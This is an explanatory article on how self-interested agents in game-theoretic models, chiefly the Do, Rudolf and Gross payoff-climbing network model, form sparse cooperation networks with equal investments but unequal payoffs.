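# How self-interested agents form cooperation networks by treating each partner differently

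## What is partner-specific cooperation?

Partner-specific cooperation is an agent's freedom to cooperate at a different level with each of its partners. For example, a researcher might spend twenty hours a week on a paper with one colleague, eight on a paper with another, two on a paper with a third, and none with a fourth who would like to work with her. Her co-authors also divide their time, partly among people she has never met. Together, these separate decisions form a network of strong and weak collaborations that nobody planned. The study of such networks draws on game theory, the mathematics of situations in which what one party gains depends on what others do. Biologists, economists and physicists have all contributed to this research.

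The researcher is an *agent*, meaning anything that adjusts its behaviour, such as a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. Her *payoff* is what she gets out of her collaborations minus their cost to her. An *investment* is the time, money or effort that one agent puts into one collaboration, and $e_{ij}$ is agent $i$'s investment in its collaboration with agent $j$. If she is agent 1 and her closest co-author is agent 2, then $e_{12}$ is twenty hours, and $e_{21}$, his investment in the same paper, might be five. Her *total investment* is the sum over all her collaborations, here thirty hours. *Patterns of cooperation* (Do, Rudolf and Gross, 2009) also uses co-authorship as the example for its model of how such networks assemble themselves. The example shows why a single investment and the total need separate names. A paper benefits both its authors more or less independently of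 how their other papers fare, but the cost to her of an extra hour on it is higher when her other papers have already filled her week.

Each agent in the network is a node, and a *link* joins two agents if at least one of them invests in their collaboration. The researcher has three links, so her *degree* is three. Links vary in strength, so the one she gives twenty hours is stronger than the one she gives two. They also have directions, because her twenty hours and her co-author's five are different contributions to the same link. If the third co-author has stopped working on their paper while she still gives it two hours a week, that link is *unreciprocated*.

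Physicists call a network adaptive when its pattern of links, or topology, and the behaviour of its nodes shape each other. *Adaptive Coevolutionary Networks* (Gross and Blasius, 2007) uses roads as an example. The road layout affects where traffic jams form, and frequent jams lead people to build new roads. Collaborations have the same feedback. The researcher's existing partners affect how many hours she has left for anyone else, and a link disappears when both collaborators reduce their hours on it to zero.

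### The prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game

Much of the theory on why a self-interested agent would invest in a partner starts from two small games. In each game, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates loses $c$ and gives the other player $b$, where $b > c > 0$. Reading a colleague's grant application is roughly similar, since the reader loses an evening and only the colleague gains. Each player is better off by $c$ if they defect, whatever the other does. So both defect and get nothing, although each would have gained $b-c$ if both had cooperated.

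In the snowdrift game, a blizzard has trapped two drivers on either side of a drift. Each can shovel or stay in the car. Getting home is worth $b$ to each driver, and clearing the drift takes labour worth $c$ in total, which they share if both shovel. *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* (Doebeli and Hauert, 2005) compares the payoffs of the two games. The numbers in brackets are for $b=3$ and $c=2$.

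| What the player and the partner do | Player's payoff, prisoner's dilemma | Player's payoff, snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | $b-c$ (1) | $b-c/2$ (2) |
| Player cooperates, partner defects | $-c$ (−2) | $b-c$ (1) |
| Player defects, partner cooperates | $b$ (3) | $b$ (3) |
| Both defect | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

The important difference between the games is in the second row. A lone cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma does worse than if nobody had cooperated, whereas a lone shoveller in the snowdrift game at least gets home. Contributing can therefore be worthwhile even when the partner contributes nothing, though letting the partner do all the work is better still. In *The origin of cooperators and defectors*, Hauert (2004) attributes this difference to who benefits from cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma only the other player benefits, while in the snowdrift game the cooperator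 does too. His example is a yeast cell that secretes an enzyme to turn the surrounding sugar into food, which neighbouring cells can also use even if they make little or no enzyme.

If the labour costs more than $b$ but less than $2b$, shovelling alone is no longer worth it and the snowdrift game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. In practice, it can be hard to tell which game is being played. According to EvoLudo, a website of tutorials on evolutionary games, even the ranking of the four payoffs is often difficult to establish in field and laboratory studies.

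In both games a player either cooperates fully or not at all, but people can give a partner any part of their working week. In the continuous versions, a player invests some amount $x$ and the partner invests some amount $y$. Doebeli and Hauert write the player's payoff in the continuous prisoner's dilemma as $B(y)-C(x)$, where $B$ is the benefit and $C$ is the cost. The player's own investment appears only in the cost, so investing less always helps the player. In the continuous snowdrift game, the payoff is $B(x+y)-C(x)$. The player's own investment now raises both the benefit and the cost, so how much to invest depends on the shapes of the two curves and on how much the partner is already investing. A joint paper is an example of the snowdrift game. In the notation for networks, agent $i$ gets $B(e_{ij}+e_{ji})-C(e_{ij})$ from working with agent $j$ alone.

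Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile in the prisoner's dilemma. *Direct reciprocity* is helping a partner because, and to the extent that, the same partner has helped before. The biologist Robert Trivers introduced the idea in 1971 as reciprocal altruism. Its best-known form is *tit-for-tat*, in which an agent cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. An agent that defects in one round therefore loses its partner's help in the next. When investments vary in size, an agent can set its next investment to $k$ times its partner's last one plus a constant $d$. With $k=1$ and $d=0$, the agent matches its partner's last investment exactly.

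### Choosing partners and choosing amounts

In partner-specific cooperation, the researcher decides how hard to work on each project separately. Discussions of cooperation in networks often confuse this with two other decisions that she can make separately. One is whom to work with at all, which is *partner choice*. The other is how hard to work in general, with the same level of effort in every project.

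The difference between these kinds of choice shows when a researcher's co-author starts to slack. If she can only choose her partners, she can stay or leave. If she must put the same effort into every collaboration, she can work less, but then she also works less with the co-authors who haven't slacked. If she can set her effort separately for each co-author, she can cut her time on that co-author's paper from twenty hours to ten and leave her other papers unchanged, or spend the ten hours on them.

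According to Do and colleagues, most network models before about 2010 let agents only choose their partners, set a single level of cooperation, or both. Agents in most models had only a few possible states, typically cooperating with all neighbours or defecting against all of them, even when they could rewire the network by replacing one partner with another. Few studies used continuous investments.

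Wardil and da Silva (2010) presented an early model in which players use different strategies against different opponents, in *Distinguishing the opponents in the prisoner dilemma in well-mixed populations*. In *Diverse strategic identities induce dynamical states in evolutionary games*, Sendiña-Nadal, Leyva and colleagues (2020) wrote that studies still typically gave each individual one strategy for all its partners. They thought this was reasonable for bacteria but unrealistic for people, who behave differently around different people. In their model, each player has a separate strategy for each neighbour, which is either to cooperate or to defect. This makes cooperation partner-specific but coarse, because a player can choose which neighbours to help but not how much to help them.

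Some recent work still uses the older assumption that an individual treats all its neighbours alike. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Variable Games in Structured Populations* (2026) lets the game, and so the stakes, vary from one neighbour to the next, but each individual is still either a cooperator or a defector. The assumption probably persists partly because it keeps models simple. A model of 100 agents has 100 cooperation levels to track if each agent has a single level, and 9,900 if each has a separate level for every other agent.

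Tit-for-tat is hard to place in this scheme. An agent that plays it with five partners, and remembers each of them separately, may end up cooperating with three and defecting against two. It follows the same rule with all five but treats them differently because they behaved differently in the past. Unlike the researcher who moves ten hours from one paper to another, it never weighs one partner against another. In the literature, *crosstalk* means that what happens with one partner affects behaviour towards another.

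### Climbing, learning and natural selection

Levels of cooperation can change over time through three quite different processes, and researchers use the word "evolution" for all of them.

The simplest to write down is the *payoff-climbing rule*, by which an agent continuously shifts each investment in the direction that raises its own payoff. With $P_i$ for the payoff of agent $i$ from all its collaborations together, Do and colleagues express the rule as

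$$\frac{d e_{ij}}{dt} = \frac{\partial P_i}{\partial e_{ij}}.$$

The right-hand side is the slope of the agent's payoff, meaning the rate at which the payoff changes as the agent invests slightly more in partner $j$. The investment grows when the slope is positive, faster if the slope is steeper, and shrinks when the slope is negative, though never below zero. The agent needs to know only this slope, and the rule involves no memory, chance or copying of others.

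Learning from experience is less tidy. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2025), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, use a rule with the name of introspection dynamics. From time to time a player compares its current payoff $\pi$ with the payoff $\pi'$ that some other strategy would have earned against the same behaviour of the partner. It then switches with probability

$$\phi = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\pi'-\pi)}},$$

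where $\beta$ measures how sensitive the player is to payoffs. At $\beta=0$ the player tosses a coin. At $\beta=2$ it adopts an alternative that is better by one point 88 per cent of the time, and one that is worse by one point 12 per cent of the time. So a learner sometimes moves downhill. Learners can also imitate. In the model of Sendiña-Nadal and colleagues, players look to their most successful neighbour and tend to copy what that neighbour did to them.

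Under natural selection, individuals keep the behaviour they inherit, but the successful ones leave more offspring, so the make-up of the population shifts from one generation to the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives the standard equation, in which the cooperators' share of the next generation is their current share multiplied by their fitness and divided by the population's average fitness. Take the prisoner's dilemma with $b=3$ and $c=2$, a population that is half cooperators, and a basic fitness of 4 before play. Cooperators then have an average fitness of 3.5 and defectors 5.5, so the cooperators' share falls from 50 per cent to about 39 per cent in a single generation.

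Average fitness also falls in this example, from 4.5 to about 4.4, even though selection favours the fitter individuals in every generation. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) argues that evolution is not in general a form of optimisation, because the success of a trait nearly always depends on how common other traits are. A result about agents that act to increase their own payoffs therefore does not carry over to natural selection without further argument.

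The word "evolution" can confuse readers here because it has more than one meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that evolution in game theory need not be biological and can mean a change in beliefs and norms. Do and colleagues call the networks that result from payoff climbing "evolved", although no agent in their model is born or dies. *Perceptual Rationality* (2025) gives its equations two readings, one in which genetic traits stay fixed for life and change only between generations, and one in which the same individuals imitate each other from one stage to the next. Couto and colleagues are unusual in including two of the processes in one model and keeping them separate. Their players learn strategies within a lifetime, while the sensitivity $\beta$ passes from parent to offspring with occasional small mutations.

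### Local optima and Nash equilibria

Two terms describe states in which change may stop, and an invented example shows how they differ. The researcher and the fourth colleague, to whom she currently gives no time, consider writing a paper together. For simplicity, they work in whole hours per week, and each person loses one point for every hour they work. Both receive the full benefit, which depends on their combined hours. A little work produces almost nothing, more work produces a paper, and extra polish after that adds less and less.

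| Joint hours | Benefit to each | Researcher's payoff if she does all the work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 6.2 | 1.2 |

The benefit is S-shaped when plotted as a smooth curve. Its *inflection point* is the level of joint investment at which the curve is steepest, here between two and three hours.

Suppose both start at zero hours. Whichever of them adds a first hour loses 0.8 points, so neither has a reason to take a small step. Zero hours each is a *local optimum*, a state that no small change improves, though a large one might. If the researcher goes straight to three hours, she gains two points, even with no help. An agent under the payoff-climbing rule moves only by small steps, so it would never reach three hours. A learner who happened to consider three hours as the alternative would switch to it 98 per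 cent of the time at $\beta=2$.

When she works three hours and her colleague works none, working more or less would lower her payoff. He receives five points without working, and would be left with 4.8 if he worked for an hour. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, a state in which no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour, by any amount. It need not be fair, and there may be several. In this example, every split of the three hours is a Nash equilibrium, including the one in which he does all the work. The snowdrift game has two, one for each driver who could shovel while the other stays in the car. A Nash equilibrium need not be good for anyone either, since the only one in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection.

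## How does a cooperation network assemble itself?

Do and colleagues studied a group of agents who all apply the payoff-climbing rule to every other agent at the same time. At the start, everyone works about equally with everyone else. The agents then drop most of these collaborations, leaving a network with comparatively few links. Agents who cooperate with each other end up with equal total investments, although none of them can see the others' totals. Do and colleagues proved this equality with algebra and ran simulations with up to 100 agents to see what the networks look like.

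### The model

The model extends the continuous snowdrift game from two players to $N$ agents. Agent $i$ can invest any amount, from zero upwards, in its collaboration with each of the others. Its payoff is

$$P_i = \sum_{j\neq i} B(e_{ij}+e_{ji}) - C(T_i), \qquad T_i=\sum_{j\neq i} e_{ij}.$$

Here $T_i$ is the agent's total investment. As in the two-player game, each partner receives the full benefit $B$ of their joint investment, $s_{ij}=e_{ij}+e_{ji}$. $B$ is S-shaped, like the benefit of the paper the researcher and her fourth colleague considered writing. The cost $C$ rises faster and faster as $T_i$ grows, since the sixtieth hour of work in a week is harder on a researcher than the tenth.

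The formula has a separate benefit for each collaboration but only one cost. Do and colleagues think this difference makes the agents' investments align. They assume it because, as in the co-authorship example, papers bring separate benefits but compete for the same hours. If each collaboration also had its own cost, every pair would decide on its joint work independently of all other pairs, and no agent would have to drop one partner to make time for another. The assumption fits less well when projects contribute to each other, for instance when two papers use the same data.

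Related models often give each agent a fixed budget instead. In *Contribution Games in Social Networks* (2010), agents divide a fixed amount of effort among their relationships, although the paper also mentions using a cost that rises with total effort. *Stability and Perfection in Constrained Weighted Network Games* (2026) likewise limits each agent's total allocation, but lets agents divide it among groups of any size, not only pairs. In the model of Do and colleagues, an agent can always work more if it accepts the cost. If all agents instead had the same budget and used all of it, the main result, that their totals are equal, would be true by assumption.

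With this payoff, the payoff-climbing rule becomes

$$\frac{de_{ij}}{dt}=B'(s_{ij})-C'(T_i),$$

where the dash stands for the slope of a curve. The first term is the marginal benefit, or what a little more effort in this collaboration would bring. The second is the marginal cost, or what a little more effort of any kind would cost the agent. The investment grows if the marginal benefit is higher and shrinks if the marginal cost is higher, until it reaches zero. The agent doesn't need to know anything about its partner's other collaborations.

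### From a complete network to a sparse one

For their simulations, Do and colleagues chose the functions

$$B(s)=\frac{2\rho}{\sqrt{\tau+\rho^2}}+\frac{2(s-\rho)}{\sqrt{\tau+(s-\rho)^2}}, \qquad C(T)=\mu T^2.$$

The number $\rho$ is the inflection point of the benefit curve, $\tau$ determines how steep the curve is there, and $\mu$ determines how much effort reduces an agent's payoff. The paper's main example network has $\rho=0.65$, $\tau=0.1$ and $\mu=1.5$. With these values, the benefit of a collaboration rises from 0 towards a ceiling of about 3.8.

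Every investment starts at about 1, with random differences of around one part in a hundred trillion. An agent with 99 possible partners starts with a total investment of 99. With the values above, one more unit of investment would subtract 297 from its payoff and add less than 0.1, so all agents cut their investments sharply and at almost the same rate. If the investments stayed exactly equal, they would stop falling at about 0.002 per partner.

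Links with little investment grow unequal because they lie far below the inflection point of the benefit curve, in the region where the curve gets steeper as investment increases. A link with slightly more investment than the agent's other links offers a slightly better return, so the agent moves effort into it, and its return improves further. Eventually some links grow past the inflection point and the others shrink to nothing.

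Which links survive depends on tiny differences at the start, so repeated runs end in different networks. Do and colleagues call this behaviour "glass-like" because molten glass also solidifies into one of a vast number of disordered arrangements. A link that has disappeared also tends not to return, because the marginal cost of investing in it exceeds the marginal benefit. In the example, the marginal benefit at zero investment is about 0.53, while the marginal cost is more than 1.5 for an agent with even one well-developed collaboration.

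Without the lower half of the S-shape, the network would never thin out. If the benefit were concave, meaning that each additional unit of effort brought less than the one before from the start, the agents of Do and colleagues would spread their effort evenly over all possible partners. *The Networked Common Goods Game* (2010) studies agents with concave utility who also divide limited resources among shared projects, and finds a Nash equilibrium that is unique in a weak sense.

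### Why the totals become equal

Suppose the researcher (agent 1) writes one paper with each of two co-authors (agents 2 and 3), who don't work with each other. All three adjust their hours until nothing changes. We can then show in three steps that their totals are equal.

1. An investment that is positive and no longer changing has a marginal benefit equal to the agent's marginal cost. She and agent 2 both invest in their paper, so this is true for both of them: $C'(T_1)=B'(s_{12})=C'(T_2)$. The middle term is the same for both because an extra hour improves the paper equally whoever works it.
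2. The cost curve becomes steeper with every additional hour. Two agents with the same marginal cost must therefore have the same total investment, so $T_1=T_2$.
3. The same argument for her paper with agent 3 gives $T_1=T_3$, and hence $T_2=T_3$. It can be repeated along any chain of reciprocated links, however long.

With the example network's values, the researcher and her two co-authors each end up investing about 0.66. Each co-author puts all of it into their only paper, and the researcher puts 0.33 into each of her two papers.

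Agents 2 and 3 have never met, yet their totals match because both are responding to their shared partner. If agent 3 works more, an extra hour on the paper they write together becomes less valuable, so the partner moves some of her time to her paper with agent 2. An extra hour there then becomes less valuable too, so agent 2 works a little less. These adjustments continue until all three have the same marginal cost again. Do and colleagues regard this kind of coordination as a possible precursor of a social norm. Everyone does the same amount of work, as under a norm, but no agent in the model expects this of the others or punishes those who do less.

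The argument depends on reciprocated links. A set of agents connected by chains of such links can be called a *cluster* (Do and colleagues call it a "bidirectionally connected component"). The level of investment depends on the pattern of links, so two clusters in the same network may settle at different levels, which differed by up to 20 per cent in the simulations. With the example values, two agents on their own invest about 0.52 each, compared with 0.66 each in the chain of three. If agents 2 and 3 also wrote a paper together, all three would invest about 0.92 each.

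Equal totals also require agents to have the same cost curve. If costs rise faster for some agents than for others, Do and colleagues expect their totals to differ while their marginal costs remain equal. In *Coordination, Differentiation and Fairness in a Population of Cooperating Agents*, Do, Rudolf and Gross (2012) examined a variant in which an agent's success lowers its costs, so cost differences arise within the model. There, agents in the same cluster have equal totals only if they also have the same number of links. Equal returns to effort are therefore the more general result, and equal totals are a special case.

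Because all agents in a cluster have the same total investment $T$, each reciprocated link there must have one of two levels of joint investment. The marginal benefit of every such link equals $C'(T)$, and an S-shaped benefit curve has the same slope at no more than two points, one below the inflection point and one above it. In practice all the links have the higher level, because collaborations at the lower level are usually unstable. Every link therefore brings the same benefit, so an agent with more links gets a higher payoff for the same total effort.

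### When a partner withdraws

Above the inflection point, the benefit curve gets flatter as investment increases, so if one partner cuts back slightly, an extra hour from the other becomes more valuable and the other works more. Suppose one agent in a pair with the example values cuts its investment from 0.52 to 0.42 and keeps it there. The other raises its own from 0.52 to 0.59, which makes up for about 70 per cent of the loss. It doesn't make up for the rest because its marginal cost rises as it works more. When the first agent is free to adjust again, both return to 0.52.

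Below the inflection point the opposite happens. If one partner cuts back, an extra hour from the other becomes less valuable, so the other cuts back too. This gives the first a reason to cut back further, and the collaboration can collapse. The same feedback amplifies increases in effort, as in the early phase of the simulations, when links that were slightly ahead of the rest moved further ahead.

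Do and colleagues write that below the inflection point any withdrawal, however slight, starts a downward spiral. Their own stability condition is a little more lenient. For two partners with a reciprocated link, it includes the requirement

$$2B''(s_{ij})<C''(T_i),$$

where two dashes stand for the rate at which a slope changes. Below the inflection point $B''$ is positive, but the condition can still hold if marginal costs rise steeply enough. An agent that cuts back then lowers its own marginal cost so much that it soon stops, and the withdrawal dies out. The inflection point therefore determines whether the partner responds by working more or less, but the cost curve also affects whether the response gets out of hand. In the example network $C''$ is 3, while $2B''$ is almost 4 at zero investment and much higher over most of the range up to the inflection point. There the spiral is the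 normal case.

Do and colleagues say that both responses to a partner's withdrawal are familiar from psychology, and point out that their agents show them without long-term memory, planning or emotional attachment. This is a simple, possible explanation of how people behave. Testing it would require knowing where a given relationship lies on its benefit curve, and the paper has no data on this.

An agent with several partners can also upset a weak collaboration by moving effort from one partner to another. If two of its links are below the inflection point, it can shift a little effort from one to the other without changing its total cost. Since both benefit curves bend upwards, it gains more on the link it favours than it loses on the other. So no agent in a stable network can have two reciprocated links below the inflection point.

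One such link is possible in principle, and this is the rare exception in which a cluster has two levels of investment. Let $a$ be the value of $B''$ at the lower link, and let $-b$ be its value at one of the agent's higher links. Stability then requires at least

$$a<\frac{b\,C''}{b+C''}.$$

The right-hand side is always smaller than $b$. The benefit curve would therefore have to bend more sharply as it levels off than it does at the lower link, and Do and colleagues report that this restriction becomes stronger as the agent's number of links increases. Their simulations could not have produced the exception because they used a benefit curve that is symmetrical about its inflection point, which makes $a$ and $b$ always equal. The simulations are therefore weak evidence on how common two-level clusters would be with other benefit curves, although the proof rules out such clusters for curves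 that level off gently.

The proof doesn't apply to the 2012 variant. Do and colleagues relied on simulations for it and never found a stable network with a link below the inflection point.

### One function for the whole network

Each agent cares only about its own payoff, but all of them together climb a single function. It is the sum of the benefits over all pairs of agents minus the sum of the costs over all agents:

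$$V=\sum_{i<j}B(s_{ij})-\sum_i C(T_i).$$

To check this, suppose only $e_{ij}$ changes. In $V$, it appears only in the benefit of the link between $i$ and $j$ and in agent $i$'s cost, so the slope of $V$ is $B'(s_{ij})-C'(T_i)$. Agent $i$'s own payoff has the same slope, so every step an agent takes under the payoff-climbing rule raises $V$. The network can't cycle, because returning to an earlier state would mean returning to a lower $V$. The stable states it reaches are local maxima of $V$.

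Do and colleagues don't write this function down, but they point out that a matrix in their stability proof, which records how the rate of change of each investment depends on every other investment, is symmetric. This symmetry is the mathematical condition for a function such as $V$ to exist. The review *Adaptive Dynamical Networks* (2023) says that interest in the field shifted in 2010, and that many models of adaptive cooperation have not been analysed with the more powerful methods that came later. This may be why the function received little attention.

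$V$ is easy to confuse with the total payoff of the population. Both partners receive the benefit of a link, so the total payoff counts it twice:

$$\sum_i P_i = 2\sum_{i<j}B(s_{ij})-\sum_i C(T_i).$$

Once the network stops changing, an agent's marginal benefit from a link equals its marginal cost. If the agent invested slightly more in the link, its own payoff would barely change, but its partner's would rise, and so would the total. The agents therefore invest less than would be best for the group, because each ignores the benefit to its partners.

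One statement in the 2010 paper therefore needs correcting, or at least a careful reading. Do and colleagues write that the final networks are "local maxima of the total payoff". A few pages earlier, they use "total payoff" for what a single agent receives from all its collaborations. In that sense the statement is roughly right, since no agent can gain by a small change of its own. But in the 2012 paper they argue that the maximal total payoff depends on the number of links in the whole network, so there they seem to mean the population's total, and in that sense the statement is wrong. The proofs of equal investments and equal benefits don't depend on this statement.

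Game theorists call a game with a function like $V$ a *potential game*, an idea Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced in a 1996 paper. When one player in such a game changes its behaviour, its payoff changes by the same amount as one common function, called the potential. This holds for $V$ with changes of any size, because an agent that rearranges its investments affects only its own links and its own cost.

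*The Strength of Local Structures in Decentralized Network Formation* (2025) applies the idea to agents who can only switch links on or off. It shows that their game has a potential if and only if the payoffs are "conservative", a term physicists use for forces that come from a single energy function. In the model of Do and colleagues, the potential exists because both partners get the same benefit from their joint work. It would still exist if agents had different cost curves. But if the partners valued a joint paper differently, one agent's effort would generally change the other's incentives more than the other's effort changed its own, and $V$ would no longer be a potential. The 2012 variant has a similar asymmetry because the value of extra effort to an agent also depends on how successful that agent already is.

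### Two agents in numbers

The smallest network shows how much the agents lose by investing too little. In a pair, each agent has only one link, and by the argument above both must invest the same amount $x$. With the example values, the payoff-climbing rule brings them to rest when

$$\frac{0.2}{\left(0.1+(2x-0.65)^2\right)^{3/2}}=3x.$$

The left-hand side is the marginal benefit at a joint investment of $2x$, and the right-hand side is the marginal cost. The solution is $x\approx 0.521$. Doubling the marginal benefit, because it goes to both, gives the investment that is best for the two together, $x\approx 0.586$.

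| | Benefit to each | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both invest 0.521 (the rule's end state) | 3.355 | 0.407 | 2.948 |
| Both invest 0.586 (the joint optimum) | 3.509 | 0.515 | 2.994 |
| From the joint optimum, one agent cuts back to 0.476 | 3.385 | 0.340 for this agent, 0.515 for its partner | 3.045 for this agent, 2.870 for its partner |

Both agents would be better off if each invested about 12 per cent more than it does under the rule. They don't stay at this joint optimum because either can gain by cutting back (last row). Cutting back raises that agent's payoff by 0.051 and $V$ by the same amount, as it should in a potential game, but lowers the partner's payoff by more than twice as much. In this respect the pair is in a mild prisoner's dilemma, although the game is a snowdrift game and both agents continue to cooperate.

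The loss here is small, less than 2 per cent of the payoff, because the benefit is already close to its ceiling. In a ring of four agents, each with two partners, the loss is about 3 per cent. Agents can lose far more by ending up in a poor pattern of links. Four agents with the example values can settle into two separate pairs (a payoff of 2.95 each), a ring (4.93 each) or a network in which they all work with one another (6.16 each). All three patterns are stable against small changes.

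Two separate pairs are therefore a local optimum but not a Nash equilibrium. An agent that invests 0.01 in a member of the other pair loses about 0.01, because its marginal cost is already higher than the marginal return on such a small investment. If it invested 0.8 at once, it would gain about 0.44, even if nobody responded. *The Strength of Local Structures in Decentralized Network Formation* shows that in a potential game with on-off links, every Nash equilibrium is a local maximum of the potential. When agents adjust their investments gradually, a local maximum need not be a Nash equilibrium, as the pairs show. Agents who follow the payoff-climbing rule would stay in their pairs indefinitely.

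## Who gains and who loses in the network that forms?

Agents in the same cluster do the same total amount of work, but those with more partners get higher payoffs, and their partners do most of the work on the projects they share. Since all agents start out almost identical, luck largely determines who gets the good positions.

### Equal work, unequal payoffs

If $T$ is the total investment of every agent in a cluster and $s$ is the joint investment in every reciprocated link, an agent with $k$ links, all of them reciprocated, has the payoff

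$$P = k\,B(s)-C(T).$$

The benefit is proportional to the agent's degree, while the cost doesn't depend on it.

An agent with $k$ links can put only $T/k$ into each on average. If the researcher's co-author has no other papers, he puts all his work into theirs. She then needs to do little on it and can spend most of her time on papers with other people. Do and colleagues describe this as a flow of investments towards well-connected agents, although nothing in the model passes from one agent to another.

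The effect is easiest to see in a star, where a central agent has several partners who work with nobody else. With $n$ partners, the centre contributes $1/(n+1)$ of the investment in each link. The payoffs in the table are calculated here with the same example values as before ($\rho=0.65$, $\tau=0.1$, $\mu=1.5$).

| Partners of the central agent | Total investment of every agent | Centre's share of each link | Centre's payoff | Payoff of each partner |
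|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 1/2 | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 1/3 | 5.88 | 2.61 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 1/5 | 11.91 | 2.31 |

When the central agent finds new partners, its old partners work more and gain less. They stay because the collaboration is still much better than nothing and because no small investment elsewhere would make them better off.

### How unequal the networks become

Do and colleagues compared their simulated networks with random graphs, in which chance alone decides which pairs have a link. The random graphs had the same mean degree, or average number of links per agent. They averaged over 100 networks of 100 agents each. Degree varied less between agents in the simulated networks at every mean degree they examined. Since payoff depends on degree, they call these networks fairer than random ones.

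It is less clear why the spread is so narrow. A likely reason is that agents with many growing links face high marginal costs and drop some of those links, while agents with few links can still build up more.

Do and colleagues (2012) suggest that some inequality remains because the best number of links for the whole network, given the benefit and cost curves, may not divide equally among the agents. If eight links were best for five agents, for example, those links would have sixteen ends, which five agents can't share equally. This can't be the whole explanation, because three agents can share three links equally and yet, as shown below, can get stuck with two links and very unequal payoffs.

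A different reason for linking can produce a much more rigid hierarchy. *Strategic Centrality and the Emergence of Core-Periphery Networks* (Arieli, Correia-da-Silva and colleagues, 2026) studies agents who pay for links to become central, meaning that many short paths connect them to others. In every Nash equilibrium of this game, every agent is linked to every member of a core, and there are no other links. A well-connected partner is attractive in this game because it gives access to its own partners, whereas in the model of Do and colleagues those other partners only compete for its time. Two separate pairs or a ring of four can therefore be stable against small changes in the model of Do and colleagues, but neither could be an equilibrium in the game of Arieli and colleagues.

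### When large groups appear

The agents may form many small groups or a few large ones. A group here means a set of agents connected by links of any kind, including unreciprocated ones, so it can be larger than a cluster. Do and colleagues varied all the parameters of their model and found that networks with a similar mean degree had similar group sizes. Large groups appeared when the mean degree was near 1.91.

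In a random graph, this happens at a mean degree of 1. The figure is higher here because the transition depends on how many other links an agent has when reached by following a link. If that number averages less than one, the path soon runs out, but if it averages more than one, the path can continue and branch through much of the network. The transition therefore comes at an average of exactly one other link, provided the degrees of linked agents are otherwise unrelated.

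In a random graph, following a link leads disproportionately often to well-connected agents, so the agents reached this way have, on average, as many other links as the mean degree. If all agents had the same degree, this average would be the degree minus one, and the transition would come at a degree of 2. The simulated networks are close to this equal-degree case. If the standard formula applies to them, a transition at 1.91 means that the variance of the degrees is only about 0.17, compared with 1.91 in a random graph with the same mean. Almost every agent would then have exactly two links.

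The mean degree also can't fall below 1 in this model. An agent with no links always gains by starting a collaboration, even if nobody helps, because its first bit of effort is almost no burden. At a mean degree of exactly 1, all agents are in isolated pairs.

The evidence for the transition comes only from small networks of at most 100 agents. In 750 networks with a mean degree of 1.91, Do and colleagues found that group sizes began to follow a power law, with many small groups and a few very large ones, as is typical of such a transition. But they call it debatable whether this is a true phase transition, and 1.91 is an estimate that could change in larger networks.

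### Three agents in a chain or a triangle

With three agents, one can work out exactly who gains from which network. The researcher and her two co-authors form a chain if the co-authors don't work with each other, and a triangle if they do. The figures are again calculated here with the example values.

| | Total investment of every agent | Joint investment in each link | Payoff of the middle agent | Payoff of each end agent | Sum of payoffs |
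|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.66 | 0.99 | 5.88 | 2.61 | 11.10 |
| Triangle | 0.92 | 0.92 | 4.93 | 4.93 | 14.79 |

If the chain became a triangle, the middle agent would lose 0.95 and each of the other two would gain 2.32, making the three together a third better off.

Under the payoff-climbing rule, the chain never becomes a triangle, because an end agent's marginal cost (1.98) is far above the marginal benefit of starting a new link (0.53). Even if both end agents put a little effort into the link at the same time, each would receive only about 1.06 per unit of its own effort.

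Whether three agents form a chain depends on how they start. If all three begin with equal investments of about 1, as in the simulations, they go straight to the triangle. A chain can form when two agents have already settled into a pair and a third arrives later. The newcomer soon concentrates its effort on one of them, and its link to the other disappears.

If an end agent can make large changes as well as small ones, its best move while the others keep their investments fixed is to cut its investment in the old link from 0.66 to about 0.51 and put about 0.84 into a new link with the other end agent. This doubles its total investment and raises its cost from 0.66 to 2.71, but its benefit rises from 3.27 to 5.63, so its payoff rises from 2.61 to about 2.93. The chain is therefore a local optimum but not a Nash equilibrium. The triangle is both, since no agent in it can gain by changing its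 own investments by any amount.

The end agent gains only if it invests heavily in the new link. If it put in less than about 0.65, it would be worse off than in the chain, however it adjusted its old investment. This threshold is almost exactly the inflection point of the benefit curve.

After the agent makes the move, the payoff-climbing rule leads the other end agent to start investing too, because its new link is valuable and its marginal cost is low. The first agent can then reduce its effort, and all three settle into a triangle with a payoff of 4.93 each.

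An end agent that plans would prefer the other end agent to move first. Immediately after one of them makes the move, the one that moved has a payoff of 2.93 and the other has 5.43. If both make the same move at once, each gets 3.82, and if neither does, both stay at 2.61. These payoffs rank in the same order as in the snowdrift game, so each agent would still rather move alone than have neither move. An agent that cares mainly about the long run has little reason to wait, because it will eventually get 4.93 whoever moves first, but an impatient one might wait for a long time.

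The step would be much smaller if the two end agents could communicate. If they agreed to invest 0.25 each in a joint paper at the same time and left their old investments unchanged, both would immediately gain about 0.35. The marginal benefit of the new link would then exceed their marginal costs, and ordinary small adjustments would take them to the triangle. The middle agent would have a reason to keep them from talking, though it has no way to do so in the model.

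Planning can therefore change which network forms and who benefits from it, but agents in a cluster may still have equal total investments. The argument for equal totals requires only that no agent can gain by slightly changing its own investments, which is also true if planners reach a Nash equilibrium.

The chain also matters to engineers who want to use the rule, because it shows that climbing in small steps can end at a local optimum with a much lower total payoff than the global maximum. *Connectivity of Cooperative Ad hoc Networks* (Georgiou, Kalogridis and colleagues, 2016) applies the rule to wireless devices that pass on each other's data, with a benefit curve of the same S-shape. The paper describes the stable state as a global maximum of the total payoff, which small steps don't guarantee.

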